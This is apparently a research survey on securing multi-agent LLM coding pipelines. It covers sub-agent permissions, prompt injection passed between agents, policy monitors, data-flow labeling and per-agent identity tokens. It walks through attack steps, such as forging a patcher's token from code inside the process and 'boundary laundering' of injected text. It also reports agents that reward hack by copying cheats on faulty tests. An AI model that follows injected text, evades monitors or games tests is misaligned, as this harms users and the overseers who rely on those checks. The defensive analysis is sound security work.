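### Sub-agents in Claude Code and Codex

The most widely used coding agents separate sub-agents much less than these proposals would. In Claude Code, sub-agents work within the main agent's session, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Each has its own instructions and conversation, but the documentation contains no guarantee that it runs in its own process. By default, it inherits the main agent's tools, apart from a few that sub-agents can't use. A developer can limit it to fewer tools, such as only those for reading and searching. If a sub-agent uses an external tool server already set up for the session, it shares the main agent's connection.

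Sub-agents can also work on a separate copy of the code repository. Claude Code then rejects shell commands that would run in the main copy. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's work, but checking commands is a weaker safeguard than a boundary that the kernel enforces.

In Claude Code, a sub-agent can have its own permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need a person's approval. But Claude Code ignores the sub-agent's setting and uses the main agent's mode if the user has chosen one that approves file edits automatically, has a second model review actions, or skips approval altogether. A developer who configured the patcher to ask before every edit would lose that protection when the user switched the main agent to one of these modes. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warned in May 2026 that sub-agents that inherit the mode that skips approval have full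 access to the system and may be less constrained than the main agent.

Claude Code also has agent teams, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes as several instances of the program working together. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* explains, however, that the default display mode is "in-process", with all teammates inside the main terminal. The alternative gives each teammate its own terminal pane.

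Codex sub-agents similarly inherit the current sandbox policy, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. If the user has changed the sandbox or approval settings during the session, Codex applies those changes to each new sub-agent, even when the sub-agent's own file sets different defaults. The sandbox can protect the computer from the agents, but it doesn't separate the patcher from the classifier, because both inherit the same policy.

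These are sensible defaults for a developer who wants one setting to govern a whole session. They also mean that a company can't assume sub-agents are isolated just because they have different names and tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, does not itself provide isolation.

### Agents that act on persuasive text

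The main objection to all these designs is that an isolated agent still reads messages that can mislead it. A patcher misled by the classifier's summary can make the harmful change from its own container, using a key that never left secure hardware. Zou and colleagues accept this objection. A prompt injection in a tool's response is well-formed data that breaks no operating-system rule, and a request from one agent to another is an ordinary message between programs.

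Supporters reply that isolation limits what an agent can do once it has been persuaded. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent fixing a bug that finds instructions in the repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may comply, but the repository's rules block the unsafe change, and the agent's permissions let it propose a fix but not merge it. The patching program could work the same way if the patcher could only propose changes. Someone else would then have to approve the merge, whereas Goswami's prototype merges patches itself.

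A second reply is that separate environments force agents to communicate through connections that an outside component can record and filter. In a shared process, malicious code could change the patcher's instructions in memory without sending any message. Filtering messages is difficult, though. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a scan that Claude Code runs on a sub-agent's final report before the main agent reads it. The scan disables text that imitates the program's control tags or the start of a new turn in the conversation, and it adds a warning if the report imitates a control tag or mentions permission settings. It never removes or rewords anything, so a plain sentence calling for an urgent change to a file would reach the main agent unchanged.

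The first reply is stronger, but it works best for agents with narrow jobs. A persuaded classifier in its own container can do little besides write a misleading summary. A patcher that has to change files without approval remains dangerous in any container, because the kernel handles the write the same way whether the vulnerability report that prompted it was genuine or forged.

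## The case for checking each action and the data behind it

An agent's identity shows who sent a request but not what prompted it. Text injected into a vulnerability report on a public page can reach the patcher through the classifier's summary. If the patcher follows that text, it makes the harmful change from its own container with a valid identity and key, so the code-hosting service has no reason to reject it.

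Researchers who favor checking each action don't object to separate identities or isolation, but argue that neither determines whether a particular action should happen. NIST's tenets similarly distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. *ActGov* (2026), a proposal for checking tool calls, notes that the same parameter may be harmless if the user supplied it and malicious if it came from an untrusted email. For example, the patcher should change a file if Alice names it, but perhaps not if an anonymous report does, even though the code-hosting service receives an identical request in both cases.

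### A policy check on every tool call

The simplest version puts a separate component, often called a reference monitor, between the model and its tools. The model proposes a call, and the monitor applies fixed rules to decide whether the tool runs. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, the agent can propose calls but can't change the policy or issue approvals. *NOMOS* (2026) also limits the evidence for its checks to facts from real tool results and the user's messages, excluding the model's own claims. If the patcher's model states that Alice approved a change, the monitor ignores the statement. This check works only if the monitor can tell Alice's messages from those another agent wrote. The coding assistants in He and colleagues' experiments did not clearly distinguish the two.

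A rule might let the patcher write only to the list of packages in one repository, and only after a person has approved the plan. The monitor would then block any change to a critical system file, regardless of what led the patcher's model to attempt it.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested this arrangement with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor that communicate through a shared record. In one attack, the researcher retrieves a document with a fabricated approval. Whatever the validator concludes, the executor needs a signed, single-use token for the task, and a separate policy component checks again whether the action is permissible. The rate of unsafe actions was 0%. In most of the tests, though, the policy copied the correct answer for each task, so while the executor obeys a correct policy, it remains unclear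 whether anyone could write one that recognizes unsafe actions.

### Security alerts along a delegation chain

An agent's permissions can also become unsafe during a task, when another agent in the chain runs into trouble. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a rule for this case. They distinguish the authority an agent originally received, D, from the authority it can use at time t:

E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

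C(t) is the set of permissions that the current security mode of this branch of the work allows. K(t) is the set that the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and the relevant agents above it. Since E(t) is an intersection, a security report can remove permissions but never add any beyond D.

Suppose Alice delegates to the supervisor, which delegates to the planner, which delegates to the patcher. When the patcher asks to write to the repository, the procedure is as follows:

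1. An enforcement point intercepts the request, and a decision point verifies the patcher's identity and the delegation path.
2. The decision point confirms that the path gives the patcher permission to write.
3. The policy determines which agents higher in the chain matter for this operation.
4. The decision point reads the latest accepted reports on those agents, on the patcher and on the branch. If a required report is missing or too old, it refuses the request.
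5. It applies the restrictions that follow from those reports.
6. The enforcement point runs the operation only if every check passes. The next request needs a new decision.

Khan and Syed work through a sample policy in which the condition of the first agent matters for writing but not for reading. In the patching program, it would give these results:

| Situation | Decision for the patcher |
|---|---|
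| No reported problems | May read and write |
| A monitor reports that the supervisor may be compromised | May read but not write |
| The report on the supervisor is missing or out of date | May not write |
| The patcher has taken in untrusted input, and the policy puts its branch in "jail" mode | May not write; other branches continue as before |
| An agent outside the chain has a problem | No new restriction |

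The patcher's credentials stay valid throughout. Alerts also travel upward, so an alert about the patcher can make the system reassess what the planner and supervisor do on the same branch.

The rule does not fully fit the public-page attack, because an alert affects only the agent concerned and those above or below it in the chain. The classifier is neither above nor below the patcher, so after an alert about the classifier, the patcher would keep its permission to write unless the policy treated both agents' tasks as one branch.

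Agent-ZTA also needs another system to detect and report the problem, and it can't stop an operation that has already begun. Khan and Syed provide a specification with worked examples but report no tests, so Agent-ZTA's speed and its effect on real attacks are unknown.

### Watching agents on high-performance computers

On a high-performance computing cluster, a large group of machines where many researchers share storage and processors, an agent usually has all the permissions of the person who started it. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call the main danger the "hijacked authorized agent", which passes every identity and permission check while following instructions in an attacker's text. Their system, AEGIS, attests the agent's actions rather than its identity.

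Each agent has a signed profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes its task requires. A monitor in the Linux kernel records when the agent opens a file, connects to a network or starts a program. Once a second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. AEGIS can then slow the job, block its file access, suspend it or end it.

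Li and colleagues staged four attacks: poisoned data in shared storage, text left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle out data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. This delay was half the reporting interval because the researchers started the attacks midway through it. By then, 50 to 519 bytes had typically leaked, enough for a password or a key. Three simpler defenses each caught two of the same four attacks.

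The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time. In tests that only opened or read files, the kernel monitor slowed those operations by 24% and 28%, which Li and colleagues regard as upper limits. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions in six workflows. If those actions were a random sample of normal work, that result would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

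AEGIS responds after an action is complete, so the patcher's harmful write would be finished before the verifier saw it. It also ties each profile to a job and records activity by process, so four agents in one process would probably share a profile broad enough for the patcher. To detect agents that pass data covertly, AEGIS looks for one agent writing a file that another then reads, but agents that share memory can pass data without a file.

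### Labeling data by its source

A policy check can refuse a write to the wrong file, but it is less able to catch a harmful write to a file the patcher is supposed to change. Data-flow tracking traces what led to the request. Most current work on data-flow tracking for agents starts from two 2025 systems, CaMeL and FIDES.

In FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, every piece of data has a label. For integrity, the label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Anything that a model produces from several inputs gets their combined label, and one untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted:

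T ⊔ U = U

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES for a single agent. Extended to the patching program, it would work like this:

1. The tool that retrieves the public report labels the text U.
2. The classifier's model reads the text, so its summary is also U.
3. The supervisor includes the summary in the patcher's instructions, which makes them U.
4. The patcher's model requests a write. The policy requires a trusted context for any action with serious consequences, so the system blocks the write or asks a person.

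Other labels record who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both. This prevents an injection from making the agent send private data to a stranger.

A rule this strict would also stop the patcher from acting on a genuine report. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. A second, quarantined model with no tools can read the text and answer a narrow question, such as whether the report concerns a certain package. The main model can then read the yes or no answer, which Costa and colleagues consider too short to carry an injection, so a policy could still allow the write. The attacker might cause a wrong answer but couldn't add a new instruction.

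CaMeL is stricter than FIDES. Its main model writes a complete program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. The data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. In FIDES, the main model can choose to read a variable's full content, but doing so makes its context untrusted.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, combined with attacks hidden in the data. Using GPT-4o, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for 21 with its policy checks off and for none with them on. An ordinary agent with labels and the same checks also fell for none, so the policy accounts for the security. Hiding text in variables is meant to preserve usefulness, which the researchers measured as the percentage of tasks completed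 when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers much of the loss outside the travel tasks, but it completes only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures were deliberate, because the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. The patching program has the same difficulty, because its purpose is to act on reports from outsiders. Other FIDES failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

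Later systems track data in finer detail. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows labels through models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. *PACE* (2026) combines data tracking with a policy check. It freezes each call's arguments so that the agent can't alter them after the check, traces the origin of each argument separately, and compares the call's effects with what the user's request permits. With such a system, a policy could require the file name to come from Alice but allow the new version number to come from the report.

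### When protected agents pass text to one another

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the team. They asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, which contained an instruction to email them to an outside address. CaMeL kept this text away from the main models of the database agent and the orchestrator. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent both the Slack message and the email.

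The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. The public report reaches the patcher in the same way. They also prove that the weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided that users can ask any agent to pass the result of one tool to another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's main model reads only the message, and the software that runs the agents' programs rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The supervisor could tell the patcher to "update the package in the attached variable", but couldn't include the classifier's summary in the instruction.

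Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to zero is only about nine attacks out of 4,745, so the benchmark seldom tests the weakness that multi-CaMeL fixes. Newer models also left little to improve, since attacks without any protection succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their text to the model have had some success against every leading model in other tests.

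Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Agents often failed because they had to commit to a plan before seeing the data that would have shown they needed another step.

Multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each agent takes requests from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave communication through shared memory to future work. LangGraph agents communicate this way, through a shared record of messages and results.

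### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also influence one another without an attacker's instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automated check had accepted it.

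When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

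Some of Vaid's experiments changed whom the record named as the source of a cheat, but none varied the agents' credentials or gave them authenticated identities. All 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. In another experiment, an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the snippet to a teammate made no difference. These results are good evidence that text in a shared record can change what other agents do without any transfer of credentials, but they don't show whether agents would trust a teammate more or less if its identity were verified.

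These results also show a risk of relying on checks. The automated check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, and its approval encouraged other agents to cheat. A stricter check, by an AI reviewer, helped only in part. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Likewise, a monitor that blocks the patcher's write may leave the text that prompted the write where other agents can read it.

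### Policies are hard to write

A monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written. In *Agenra*'s example, the monitor follows its rule and looks up the recipient in an address directory, but the directory has been compromised and returns the attacker's address. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that fixed rules give the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. It is also hard to know in advance which files a rule for the patcher should allow.

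One reply is that many organizations already have written policies that software can translate into rules. *NOMOS* does this and then checks each tool call in microseconds, without using a model. In 250 simulated airline conversations, a comparison system in which a model reads the whole conversation before every change made 347 extra model calls and lengthened the average run by 74%. Automatic translation saves work, but it can't supply a rule missing from the written policy.

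Speed is a problem mainly when the check needs a model or a person. At 5 microseconds each, 200 checks would take a millisecond. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a session may include hundreds of calls and that the obvious shortcuts for slower checks are unsafe. For example, if the monitor reuses an earlier decision that the patcher may write, the patcher can still write after it has read injected text.

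### Strict tracking blocks useful work

Labels tend to spread because a model's output takes the label of everything the model has read, even if most of it was irrelevant. After a while, an agent can do very little without permission. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reply in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison with agents that lack data tracking is unfair. In practice, those agents often ask a person before every action with serious consequences, whereas an agent with tracking has to ask only when an action would break the policy.

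The agent PRUDENTIA adds planning to FIDES. It is given the policies and labels and must justify reading an untrusted variable. It can also ask a person to vouch for the data once instead of approving each resulting action, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every such action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8 across all completed tasks), although it completed slightly fewer tasks.

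PRUDENTIA blocked every attack on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, and needed no approvals. Attacks hijacked the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which don't require the agent to act on what it reads. For harder tasks, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would reject any harmful request. A person fooled into vouching for a forged report would give its text the same trust as Alice's instructions.

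Another reply is to remove unnecessary labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call. With a small open model, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels while keeping the labels on almost all the calls that carried out an attack. This is less certain than keeping every label, since it missed a real influence in 3.9% of runs.

Confining sensitive tools to particular agents can also reduce the loss of usefulness, as *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found. In the patching program, the classifier could read the reports and send the patcher only a severity level and the name of a package already in the repository, each chosen from a fixed list. The patcher could then keep its permission to write without reading an outsider's text.

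## What an agent's identity proves when memory is shared

A rule that allows the patcher to write and forbids the classifier from writing is useful only if the service enforcing it can tell the two agents apart. If they run in separate containers, an outside service can tell from the connection which one is calling. If they share a process, the service has to rely on what the process sends to identify the caller.

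If the patcher's code can make the process send a signed request to the code-hosting service, malicious code elsewhere in the process can make it send the same bytes, because it can read the same memory and call the same functions. The service can't tell the two requests apart, and stronger cryptography doesn't change this. When such code may be present, an agent's signature proves only that the request came from the process or from someone who copied its keys.

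Many attackers can't run code in the process, however, and against them the signature proves more.

### Three attackers

- An attacker with text only has planted an injection that steers the classifier's model. The classifier can send messages to other agents and call its own tools with any arguments they accept, but it can't read memory.
- An attacker with code in the process can read and change its memory and call any function in it, including the patcher's tools.
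- An attacker who controls the orchestrator or the identity library has taken over code that the other agents rely on. The identity library attaches an agent's name to each request, as the shim does in Agentic JWT. A malicious release of it would be in place before any agent starts.

In experiments by Triedman and colleagues, text on a web page led agents to run an attacker's program. If a developer lets agents run code inside the main process, one successful attack of this kind can expose everything in that process's memory.

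### Five designs compared

In this comparison, the attacker starts from the classifier and wants to make a harmful change to the code repository. Every service performs its optional checks, and each agent with its own key has only the permissions it needs, so the table shows each design at its best.

| Design | Text only | Code in the classifier's process | Control of the orchestrator or identity library |
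|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | Service sees only the program; classifier can write if its tool allows it | Service sees only the program; attacker can write | Same as with code |
| Key per agent in shared memory | Agent's name is reliable; classifier can't write but may persuade the patcher | Agent's name may be false; attacker can write as the patcher | Same as with code |
| One identity per workload | Service sees only the program; classifier can write if its tool and token allow it | Service sees only the program; attacker can write | Same as with code |
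| Isolated agents with their own keys | Agent's name is reliable; classifier may persuade the patcher | Agent's name is reliable; attacker may persuade the patcher | Orchestrator can tell the patcher to write; a malicious library can write from the patcher's own environment |
| Isolated agents and per-action checks | Agent's name is reliable; policy can block the write | Same as with text | Policy can block the write if it doesn't rely on their reports |

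When agents share a credential, the service can't check which agent sent a request. An attacker who controls only text can only use the classifier's tools or try to persuade the patcher. Code running in the process, or a malicious orchestrator or library, can take the credential and send the request itself.

Giving each agent its own key helps protect against malicious text because uncompromised code handles the keys. Whatever the classifier's model has read, the framework calls the classifier's tool and the library signs the request with the classifier's key, so the service refuses the write. Malicious code in the process can bypass this protection by using the patcher's key. A malicious signing library already has access to that key, and malicious orchestrator code can read it from the shared memory.

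With one identity per workload, the kernel and the container platform can identify the program but not any agent in it. All code in the process can use the key that signs the program's requests, so malicious code there can sign new ones. If that code copies the key and certificate, the attacker can also impersonate the program from elsewhere until the certificate expires. A narrow token can limit which tools the classifier can use, but code in the process can use the patcher's token instead.

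Isolation keeps the patcher's key away from code in the classifier's container unless that code breaks out. It helps less against a malicious orchestrator, because the patcher takes instructions from it. The patcher would correctly appear in the log as the source of a write that the attacker wanted. A malicious library is worse still if every container loads it, because the attacker then has code in all of them.

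Zou and colleagues would give each sub-agent its own process tree (a process and any others it starts) so that the kernel can tell the sub-agents apart. They would do the same for tasks that one agent runs at the same time, which they call threads. Threads normally share memory, so separating these tasks requires real processes. The paper's guarantees also assume that agents have no credentials or file access outside the monitored routes.

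Only the last design can stop a write that the patcher's own model requested. Zou and colleagues treat a bad decision that breaks no rule as a reliability problem outside their threat model, so the policy still has to cover that case. The check also needs its own evidence of what Alice approved, because a compromised orchestrator can misreport it.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes a delegation service outside the agents that keeps the full history of each delegation chain and checks every call against a list of permitted tools. Its designers call it immune to prompt injection because it never follows text as instructions. However, one of its checks uses a language model to judge whether one text follows from another, so misleading text might cause a wrong decision.

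### Agentic JWT against code in the process

Goswami presents per-agent keys as a defense against impersonation inside a process. An attacker with code in the patching program could try to get around it as follows:

1. Read the program's ordinary access token from memory.
2. Copy the patcher's checksum from one of its earlier tokens.
3. Request a token in the patcher's name, listing the supervisor and planner as the agents that delegated the task and the approval step as complete.
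4. Sign a write request with the patcher's private key, or call the shim's function for signing.
5. Send the request and the token to the code-hosting service.

This doesn't involve the patcher's model. The first step is enough to reach the authorization server because Goswami's draft lets an ordinary client-level token protect the address where the shim requests tokens. That token shows which application is asking, but not which agent. The checksum doesn't prove which agent is asking either, because it isn't secret and the server accepts the value that the requester reports.

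The requester also supplies the delegation chain as a list of names. The server should confirm that the agents are registered and that each parent authorized the delegation, but the request contains no signature from the parents. The server's signature on the issued token prevents later changes to the chain, but it doesn't prove that the chain was true when the server signed it.

*HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording delegation, has several parties sign a chain of steps that they can only add to. An attacker would need a party's key to forge that party's step, but in a shared process the attacker may have all the keys.

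The draft is inconsistent about approval. The required checks rely on the program's own list of completed steps, but a diagram shows the authorization server asking the user and receiving the answer directly. If a developer follows the diagram, code in the process can't forge the user's approval. Even then, the attacker could wait for Alice to approve a genuine plan and use that approval for a different change, because the token doesn't specify the content of the patch.

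The sample token request in Goswami's June version adds another risk. It labels the token that the shim presents as an administrator's token, which is also what the reference implementation requires for registering agents. The two operations need different scopes, so a careful developer would use separate tokens. If the running program held one token for both, the attacker could:

- change one word in the patcher's prompt
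- register the result as a new version of the patcher, with the attacker's own public key
- obtain tokens tied to that key, since the server always uses the latest registration

The attacker would no longer need the patcher's private key. The real patcher's requests would start to fail, which an administrator might notice.

### Where the private keys are

Without that shortcut, the attack depends on access to the patcher's private key, and neither the paper nor the draft specifies where the program keeps it. Goswami writes in one part of the paper that each agent generates or receives its key pair, and in another that the shim "derives" the key. He doesn't name the input, and a derived key is only as secret as its input. A developer may also register agents from a deployment script, in which case the private key has to get from the script to the running program.

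The shim signs requests from inside the process, so the simplest implementation keeps all four private keys in the process's memory. Moving them to secure hardware would prevent copying but not misuse. Web developers have the same problem when an attacker injects a script into a page. According to IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a browser can hold a private key that scripts can't read, but the injected script can still make the browser sign requests, and there is "most likely no feasible defense" except preventing the injection.

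*DPoP Attacker Model*, a list of possible attacks on DPoP, raises the question of whether this attack is out of scope. It also describes an attacker who prepares signatures in advance and uses them later. A server can prevent this by requiring each signature to include a recent number chosen by the server, but a script that is still running can include that number.

### Goswami's defenses

Goswami's main defense inside the process is the bridge identifier, which identifies an agent from the chain of running functions. He calls this context "unforgeable", but Python code can add the patcher's function to the chain by calling it, or replace the function that carries out the search.

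The shim can also send a checksum of its own code. The authorization server publishes the official values so that other services can check the checksum against them, but a modified shim could send the published value. The draft lists validation of the shim among its safeguards but doesn't include this checksum in the token request.

The paper also mentions an optional attestation profile based on secure hardware but doesn't develop it. An enclave around the whole program would leave the agents sharing memory. An enclave around only the shim would protect the keys, but the shim would still depend on code outside the enclave to identify the calling agent.

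All these defenses depend on the assumption in Goswami's zero-trust model that the agent program is untrusted but the shim is trusted. But the program loads the shim into its own memory, so an attacker who controls the program can control the shim too.

Some guarantees are more durable than others:

| Guarantee | Text only | Code in the process or a malicious shim |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier can't use a token as the patcher | Holds if the service checks signatures | Fails |
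| The agent's configuration matches its registration | Holds for the prompt template, not for text inserted into it | Fails |
| The delegation chain is accurate | Holds for calls the shim tracks, not for influence through text | Fails |
| The patcher can't skip approval | Holds if the server requires workflow checks | Holds only if the server gets the approval directly from the user |
| Permissions stay within set limits | Holds for each agent if the server stores its limits | Holds only for all agents combined |

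The last row means an attacker who can run code can get at most the agents' combined permissions. In the patching program, those are the same three permissions that a shared credential would grant.

### Earlier attempts to separate code within a process

Programmers tried to enforce boundaries within a process long before AI agents. Java's Security Manager is a close precedent for the bridge identifier. Starting in 1998, the Java runtime could examine the chain of running functions when a program tried to open a file, and refuse if any of them came from code without permission, though trusted code could exempt its callers from this check.

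Java had an advantage over Python here, because its runtime prevented ordinary code from reading arbitrary memory. But in 2012 and 2013, attackers found flaws in Java's trusted libraries that let code from a web page turn off the Security Manager. Permissions were also hard to write, and few companies used the Security Manager on servers. Java's developers marked it for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in 2025. They pointed users to containers and other protections outside the process.

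The Security Manager also did not account for influence from functions that had already finished. If an untrusted function returned a file name and trusted code then deleted that file, the untrusted function was no longer in the call chain. The classifier's summary can influence the patcher in the same way.

Object capabilities control access without checking who is calling. Code can use an object only if it has received a reference to that object, and code can't forge references. The classifier would never receive a reference to the patcher's signing function. In 1988, Hardy presented capabilities as the remedy for the confused deputy.

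This approach needs a language without hidden routes from one object to another. The E language and restricted forms of Java and JavaScript were designed that way, but ordinary Python has many such routes, and agent frameworks written in Python have the same weakness. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, built a sandbox inside the Python interpreter but abandoned it in 2013 as broken by design, after other programmers kept finding ways out. He recommended putting the whole interpreter inside a sandbox instead.

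Memory protection keys use the processor to divide a process's memory. On Intel processors, a program can assign its memory pages to as many as 16 groups and turn access to each group on or off for each thread. Switching is fast because it doesn't involve the kernel, but any code that can execute the switching instruction can give itself access. A 2019 research system, ERIM, prevented untrusted code from using that instruction and protected a web server's encryption keys with little slowdown. The following year, other researchers bypassed ERIM and a similar system. Some of their attacks used the kernel to read the protected memory, which made the kernel a confused deputy.

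Separation inside a process can work when developers design for it. Cloudflare runs code from many customers in one process, with each customer's JavaScript in its own compartment and a second sandbox around the process. A developer could put the classifier and the patcher in such compartments, and the software hosting them could then identify the caller. This would mean rebuilding a LangGraph or CrewAI program, since adding a library would not create the compartments.

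### What identities in shared memory still offer

The best argument for per-agent identities, even when agents share memory, is that many failures don't involve hostile code in the process. A model may call the wrong tool, or a report containing injected instructions may lead the classifier to request a write. A token limited to `vulnerability:read` stops both. Most published attacks on multi-agent programs also begin with text.

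Separate identities also make logs more useful. As long as the identity library works correctly, the log records which agent sent each request, so an administrator can find the one that malfunctioned. The log becomes unreliable only when an attacker has code in the process, which is also when investigators would need it most.

This reply justifies using such identities to limit mistakes and text-only attacks, but not Goswami's stronger guarantee that agents "cannot impersonate other agents within the same process space". Microsoft is more cautious about its Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions from inside their process. Zou and colleagues report that Microsoft describes it as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

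### An experiment that could settle the question

Goswami's planned comparison of ordinary and intent tokens could test the stronger guarantee if he added an attacker who uses another agent's key. His own list of threats includes code injected into memory and an attached debugger, so this attacker is within the protocol's scope. A fuller experiment would work like this:

1. Build the patching program in all five designs, with the same models, tools and vulnerability reports.
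2. Record from outside the program which agent's code caused each request. The researchers could run it in a virtual machine and trace it from the host.
3. Let one team write malicious reports, and let it revise them after each failure.
4. Give a second team code execution through one of the classifier's tools.
5. Give a third team control of the orchestrator in some trials and the identity library in others.
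6. Count harmful writes, requests under the wrong agent's name and legitimate repairs that the system refused.

The guarantee against impersonation in shared memory would be false if the code-hosting service accepted a write in the patcher's name that the patcher's model never requested. In an ordinary Python program, the team with code would very likely get such a write accepted. Repeating the trial with the keys in a separate signing service would show whether moving them helps when that service can't identify the caller.

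Tests with text need more trials because models don't always respond the same way. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300).

The experiment could not show how often real attackers go from controlling text to running code. To find out, researchers would have to sort actual incidents by what the attacker could do at each stage. If attackers rarely get to run code, separate keys would prevent much of the misuse that separate credentials can prevent, even if the keys are stored in shared memory. If attackers often run code through tools that execute programs, developers should at least move those tools, and any agent with sensitive permissions, into separate processes.

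## What counts as one agent

Running the patcher and the classifier in separate processes would keep their keys apart, but it wouldn't determine when two agents count as the same one. If a developer adds a sentence to the patcher's prompt, the company has to decide whether the revised patcher keeps its permission to write. If Alice and Bob each start a copy of the patcher, the code-hosting service has to treat the copies as one agent or as two.

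In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task, and how to connect it to a person's identity when someone has to approve an action. The answers depend on which access decision the agent's identity has to support.

### Five things an identity could attach to

| Identity attaches to | What stays constant | What ends the identity | Access decision it supports |
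|---|---|---|---|
| A registered name | The name and whoever is responsible for it | An administrator retires the name | May the patcher ever write to this repository? |
| A configuration | The prompt, tools and model settings | Any change to them | Is this the version that the company reviewed? |
| A running instance | One copy, with its memory and history | The copy stops | Has this copy read untrusted text or used up its budget? |
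| A task | The goal and its limits | The task finishes or expires | Is this write part of the repair that Alice approved? |
| An agent and its user | The agent and the person it serves | The person withdraws consent, or either one leaves | May Alice change this file, and has she let the patcher do it for her? |

One token can carry several of these. The token in Goswami's draft has a name, a configuration hash and a workflow step, but no field for the running copy or the user. Its workflow identifier names a procedure rather than a particular repair. If the program is repairing two packages at once, the patcher's tokens for both have the same workflow values, so it is hard to tell which repair an approval is for.

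The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answers a separate NIST request about agent security. The foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on OAuth. Its working group on threats also counts at least five identities in an agent system, but a different five: the code, the running instance, the context that shapes its behavior, the holder of the credential, and the subject for whom the agent acts. The group warns that security reviews often treat these identities as one and miss weaknesses in how they interact.

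### Fixed names and short-lived permissions

Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and that they have a durable identity. A durable identity lets an investigator look up an agent months later and lets a policy engine compare the agent's current behavior with last month's. Giving the agent a new identity for every task would erase that history.

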